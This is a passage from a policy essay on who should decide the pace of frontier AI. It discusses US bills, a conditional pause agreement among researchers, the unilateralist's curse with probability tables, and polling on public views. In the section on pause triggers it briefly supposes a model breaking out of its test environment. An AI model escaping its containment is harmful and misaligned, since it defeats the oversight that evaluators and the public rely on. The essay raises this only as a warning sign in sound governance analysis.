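As a next step, Amodei's November essay proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit that prevents full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law. To hold China back in the meantime, he supports three bills on chips, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

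In early December, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI before it, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

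Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with pace. Requiring approval before release would delay what customers can use, but a company could still use an unreleased model to build the next one unless the regulator also restricted internal use. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, by which time some forecasters expect AI to already do research better than people. The November elections will change the balance of power in Washington, which may help such bills, but Trump has said he opposes any robust regulation.

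### A conditional commitment among researchers

Researchers could try to reach an agreement without waiting for Congress or their employers. In 2023, *Coordinated Pausing* described four versions of a scheme for companies. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure, when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. In stronger versions they agree on the conditions in advance, share a single auditor, or face a legal duty to stop. A version for individuals would need similar parts:

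1. **A signing threshold.** Each researcher privately tells an independent administrator how many others would have to stop before he or she would. Nobody learns the names until enough people have signed.
2. **A trigger.** The promise takes effect when a specified event happens, such as an outside evaluator confirming that a frontier model has passed an agreed danger level.
3. **A limited stop.** Signers stop work that makes frontier models more capable, but can continue with safety, security and existing products.
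4. **A check.** Evaluators inside the companies confirm that the work has stopped, and tell the signers if it hasn't.
5. **An end.** Work resumes when the companies have met stated safety conditions, or on a fixed date unless the signers renew the promise.

The threshold protects people from stopping alone. Suppose that out of 100 researchers, 20 would stop if at least 20 did, another 30 if at least 50 did, and another 30 if at least 80 did, while the last 20 would never stop. Without a scheme, nobody would go first. The administrator, who knows everyone's conditions, can see that 80 people are willing to stop together.

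Such an agreement can also collapse easily. If five of the first 20 change their minds, only 15 people are willing to stop at the first threshold, 45 at the second and 75 at the third. No group is large enough to meet its threshold, so nobody stops.

A low threshold is easier to reach but achieves less. In the earlier example of a milestone two years away, stopping a tenth of the research effort caused a delay of about three weeks, and stopping half caused a delay of five and a half months, provided that nobody replaced the people who stopped. Only about a tenth of Anthropic's employees had signed the July statement by its first evening, and it committed them to nothing. The proportion among researchers may be higher, since the company also employs salespeople and lawyers, but a threshold of half would still be very ambitious. The administrator should also count each company separately, because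 if most of the people who stopped worked at Anthropic, they would mainly be handing its lead to OpenAI and Google.

The trigger could also fail. Anthropic spent months testing for biological risk without getting a clear answer, and signers with valuable shares in their companies would have a reason to treat unclear results as evidence of safety. The agreement would have to specify in advance who decides when results are unclear, and whether doubt means stopping or continuing. A visible event, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, is easier to agree on, but it occurs only once the danger has appeared.

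Employers might dismiss people who refuse to do their jobs, leaving the staff who worry least about safety. Employers would have less reason to dismiss signers if they could move to safety work, as Anthropic's transferred staff did. A pact between employees of competing companies also carries a legal risk because it might look like an agreement between the companies themselves, especially if executives sign it or help organise it.

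AI could also replace researchers who stop work. A company that lost half its researchers might make up much of the loss by relying more on its models. If AI researchers become more valuable to companies than human ones in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, human researchers would have much less leverage when they threaten to stop work.

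## Who is entitled to set the pace

A pact like this would let a few thousand researchers decide how fast AI advances for everyone else. They and their employers largely do so already. If a new model caused a global catastrophe, its developers would suffer too, so they have a personal reason to be careful. But they would be a tiny fraction of the victims, and they collect a much larger fraction of the rewards. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and writes that its competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay.

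Suppose, to invent some figures, that training the next model creates a 0.1% chance that everyone dies and earns one of its researchers a million dollars. She might accept that risk for herself, as people accept dangerous jobs for higher pay. But a miner who does this mainly risks his own life, while she would be risking everyone's, with an expected toll of about eight million deaths. Some of the people she puts at risk would benefit from the model too, and a person with an incurable disease might want it more than she does, but she hasn't asked any of them whether they accept the risk.

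### Why the most optimistic group decides

Even if nobody cared about money, letting each group decide for itself would lead to too much risk. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what happens when any one of several groups can take a step that affects everyone. Some groups will overestimate its value and others will underestimate it, but the step happens if even one group goes ahead. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the 1850s. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who thought a few could do little harm, imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

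Suppose a step is in fact harmful, and each of *N* groups has an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial. The probability that at least one group takes it is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If ten groups could train a dangerous model and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%. That leaves about a 65% chance that at least one group trains it. To lower that chance to 10%, every group would have to cut its error rate to about 1%.

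| Groups able to act | Chance of the mistake if each decides alone | Chance if all obey a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.015% |

The figures in the last column are too optimistic for AI. Companies use similar tests and read the same papers, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, the chance would be 10% in every cell of the table, and voting wouldn't help. Real companies are somewhere between these two cases.

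In the model, a step is also equally good or bad whoever takes it. Companies that race for the sake of safety deny this, since each thinks the same AI system would be safer in its own hands. But the most optimistic company is likely to misjudge that too.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that Joseph Rotblat, who later resigned from the Manhattan Project, may have been an earlier case. In 1939 he realised that uranium might produce an enormous explosion, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he changed his mind and confided in his colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat came to think he had overestimated the German threat.

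### Deferring to others, and when not to

The simplest remedy is for the groups to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This often fails because people can read the same evidence and still disagree, and sometimes the evidence is dangerous to share. AI companies also have trade secrets to protect.

A group can instead correct its own judgement. Experienced bidders at an auction know that the winner has usually overestimated the prize, so they bid less than they think it is worth. A laboratory about to go ahead alone should ask why nobody else has. In one version of the model, the typical error in a group's estimate is 1 unit. A group should then act only if it estimates the step to be worth at least 0.54 units when two groups could take it, or at least 1 unit when four could. The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the related point that not all agents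 are subject to the unilateralist's curse. But few people can do this calculation for a real decision, and a company with a product to launch has a motive to get it wrong.

The remaining remedy is to keep one's opinion but let somebody else decide, or "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would work, because tall people aren't especially optimistic. More sensibly, groups can follow existing laws or hold a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each can choose to act only if it expects a majority to agree.

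A vote raises the problem of who gets to vote. If only those able to take the step can vote, the electorate is biased, because people who thought the step was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to take it. A vote among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would leave out every researcher who refused to join them out of fear of what they were building, as well as everyone else the result affects. But a company that intends to ignore an unfavorable result has a weak claim to vote.

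Deferring to the majority can also block good actions. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues answer that a wider electorate might have supported him, and that people may remember dissidents who turned out to be right more readily than those who did harm. They also grant that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past, when most people were too deferential. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, sides with the dissidents and observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else.

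This is a good objection to a general habit of conformity. It matters less for AI, because training a dangerous model is harder to undo than publishing a document. An employee who reveals that a company is hiding a danger is more like Ellsberg, and a rule for pacing AI could protect such employees while still restricting training.

Giving every group a veto would reduce the risk of releasing a dangerous model but increase the risk of blocking a safe one. If all ten groups had to consent, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them blocked it. A majority vote makes both mistakes less likely. People who think a catastrophe would be much worse than a delay can reasonably ask for more than a bare majority, as long as they accept that this will sometimes block a valuable model.

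### Companies as judges of their own pace

Self-interest makes the curse worse. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is sincere, but argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". His evidence is that Amodei, though very worried, did not delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

Karpf applies this to the outside evaluators Anthropic has invited in. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, who have power because the law puts them there and the government can impose large fines. Karpf asks who will pay the evaluators. He argues that they won't be independent if the AI industry's own funders pay them as much as Anthropic's engineers earn, and that they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earn a fifth as much for similar work. He expects a relationship like the one between Enron, the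 energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. METR's study of Anthropic somewhat supports this worry, since the company decided how much of the evidence METR could publish.

"Cannot be aligned" is too strong, though, and Karpf's own remedy would work only if it were wrong. He wants governments to hold companies liable when their products hack websites, which would make caution profitable because companies would slow down to avoid ruinous fines. Amodei has moved closer to this position since September by supporting liability for careless harm and a law that requires evaluators. They still disagree about how far the industry should shape the rules. Karpf has the better argument there, because a company can know which rules would work and still prefer the ones that hurt its rivals most.

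### Whether limits would protect the leaders

Other critics think the leading companies would gain from a slowdown. Doctorow (2026) notes in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* that customers can switch chatbots at almost no cost. A company that has just paid for an expensive model may lose its customers as soon as a rival releases a better one, so it has to start on the next. The companies could agree to stop competing, but this would be illegal and would leave the market to cheap Chinese open-weight models. Doctorow argues that a panic about superintelligence could solve both problems by persuading the government to exempt the companies from competition law and ban the Chinese models. He adds that large technology companies have colluded before, for instance by secretly agreeing not to hire one another's engineers.

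Investors have given similar warnings. *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) discusses what would happen if a handful of laboratories came to dominate AI. Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist, considers open models critical for security, innovation and competition. He has a stake in the matter, since his firm invests in start-ups, and *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) had already called bad government policy the greatest threat to small technology companies. *AI Safety or Market Control?* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports a warning from another investor, Joe Lonsdale, that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI support could create an oligopoly. His warning is harder to dismiss because he has invested in Anthropic and would presumably profit from its dominance.

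These critics may be right about the companies' motives, but that doesn't show how dangerous AI is. Bengio and many others with no frontier model to sell have the same fears. Fudenberg and Koh offer a partial reply, since the companies in their model may slow down without government help. But they assume that development itself costs nothing, so their model leaves out the saving that Doctorow suspects the companies are after.

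Whether a limit protects the leaders depends mostly on how lawmakers write it. A speed limit on the frontier alone would restrict the leaders first and give everyone else time to catch up, which is the opposite of what Doctorow fears. An approval process that cost $50 million per model would be a minor expense for Google but could put a start-up out of business. Lawmakers can avoid much, but not all, of this harm by covering only the most capable models. Followers would still need the same safeguards once their models became equally dangerous, and permanently exempting open-weight models would only postpone the danger by several months.

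### What researchers want

The 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, discussed earlier, found them divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. They also disagreed widely about the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) looks at one of that survey's questions, about the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures. When each developer decides alone, people who think the risk is low set the pace.

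More recent evidence comes from smaller or less representative groups. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about when it would happen and how to govern it. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. Far more people signed the employees' statement of July 2026, but they were self-selected.

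Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a survey in which Field asked when "we should build AGI" and offered four answers: never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible. Someone who wants a two-year delay and someone who wants a permanent ban would both tell an ordinary pollster that AI is moving too fast, but they could choose different answers to Field's question.

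### What the public wants

Americans are much less divided. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC research centre from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four percent said that AI in the United States was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

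Other polls give similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found in February that 63% of respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly, although 16% were not sure. Fewer people called the pace about right (19%) or too slow (2%) than in the AP-NORC poll, so the majority for "too fast" probably doesn't come from people guessing. In late May, YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans, independents and every age group thought the same.

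The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, would give public opinion formal weight, because its proposed ban on superintelligence could end only with both a scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". It defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates among the signers, along with religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' own poll found 64% support for the proposal and 5% for the status quo.

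Requiring both conditions would make approving an unsafe project less likely and rejecting a safe one more likely. Suppose scientists and the public each had an independent 30% chance of approving an unsafe project. The chance that both approved it would be only 9%. But if each also had an independent 30% chance of rejecting a safe project, the chance that at least one rejected it would be 51%. The signers evidently think approving an unsafe project is a much worse mistake than rejecting a safe one. They don't say what counts as consensus or strong support, or who would measure it, so a government that adopted the idea would have to decide both.

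### What a majority can justify

The polls are good evidence that most Americans haven't consented to the present pace of AI development. A company can't claim to be racing on the public's behalf when eight times as many people think AI is moving too fast as think it is moving too slowly. In a democracy, that is a strong reason for elected officials to address it.

But a poll can't measure the danger, and people who answer "too fast" could want anything from a six-week delay to a permanent ban. They also don't have to give anything up when they answer. Some of the 64% might change their minds if slowing down meant waiting two more years for a cancer drug, and some of those content with the pace might change theirs if they thought the risk of extinction was 5%. A pollster could ask about these trade-offs directly, but the answers would still come from one country with about 4% of the world's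 people, and future generations would have no say.

Researchers know more about how AI systems fail, so surveys of their risk estimates should influence anyone who sets the pace. That expertise doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk other people should accept. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 5% chance of killing him, but the patient chooses whether to have it.

### Researchers, companies or governments

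Each candidate for making the decision has a serious weakness.

| | Knowledge | Incentives | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Understand the models, but often only their own company's | Pay, shares and curiosity, but also conscience and reputation | To employers and colleagues |
| Companies | Know most, including about unreleased models | Profit and fear of rivals | To investors, and to courts after harm |
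| Governments | Depend heavily on companies and evaluators | Elections, economic growth and rivalry with other countries | To their own voters, in democracies |

Governments have the best claim to set the pace because their main weakness, a lack of access and expertise, is the easiest to fix. A law can require companies to show evaluators their unreleased models, and the government can hire people who understand the results. No similar reform would make a company answerable to the people it endangers, short of putting it under public control.

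Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lack confidence in the US government's ability to regulate AI properly. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Trump has resisted a slowdown for fear of helping China. Companies can also capture the government that regulates them, and officials can use their powers to favor friends. These problems are reasons for published rules, independent evaluators and court review, but they only weakly support leaving the decision with the companies, which voters can't remove.

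Until a government acts, researchers and companies have to make their own choices, but they need less authority to slow down than to speed up. A company that advances the frontier exposes everyone to the new danger. If it holds back instead, the larger decision stays open, and the public loses little as long as others continue to develop the same benefits. This argument gets weaker as more companies hold back together, because patients would then wait longer for cures. A joint slowdown therefore needs public approval more than a single company's delay does.

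National governments can't settle the matter alone, because the curse applies to them too. If the United States and China each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, the chance that at least one of them did would be 19%. Neither country's citizens can vote in the other, and people in the rest of the world have no say in either. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests first surveying American and Chinese experts about the risks they see and the most promising ways to deal with each. It predicts contradictory answers and no clear majority for now, but experts in the two countries may unexpectedly agree on some points, which would give negotiators a place to begin.
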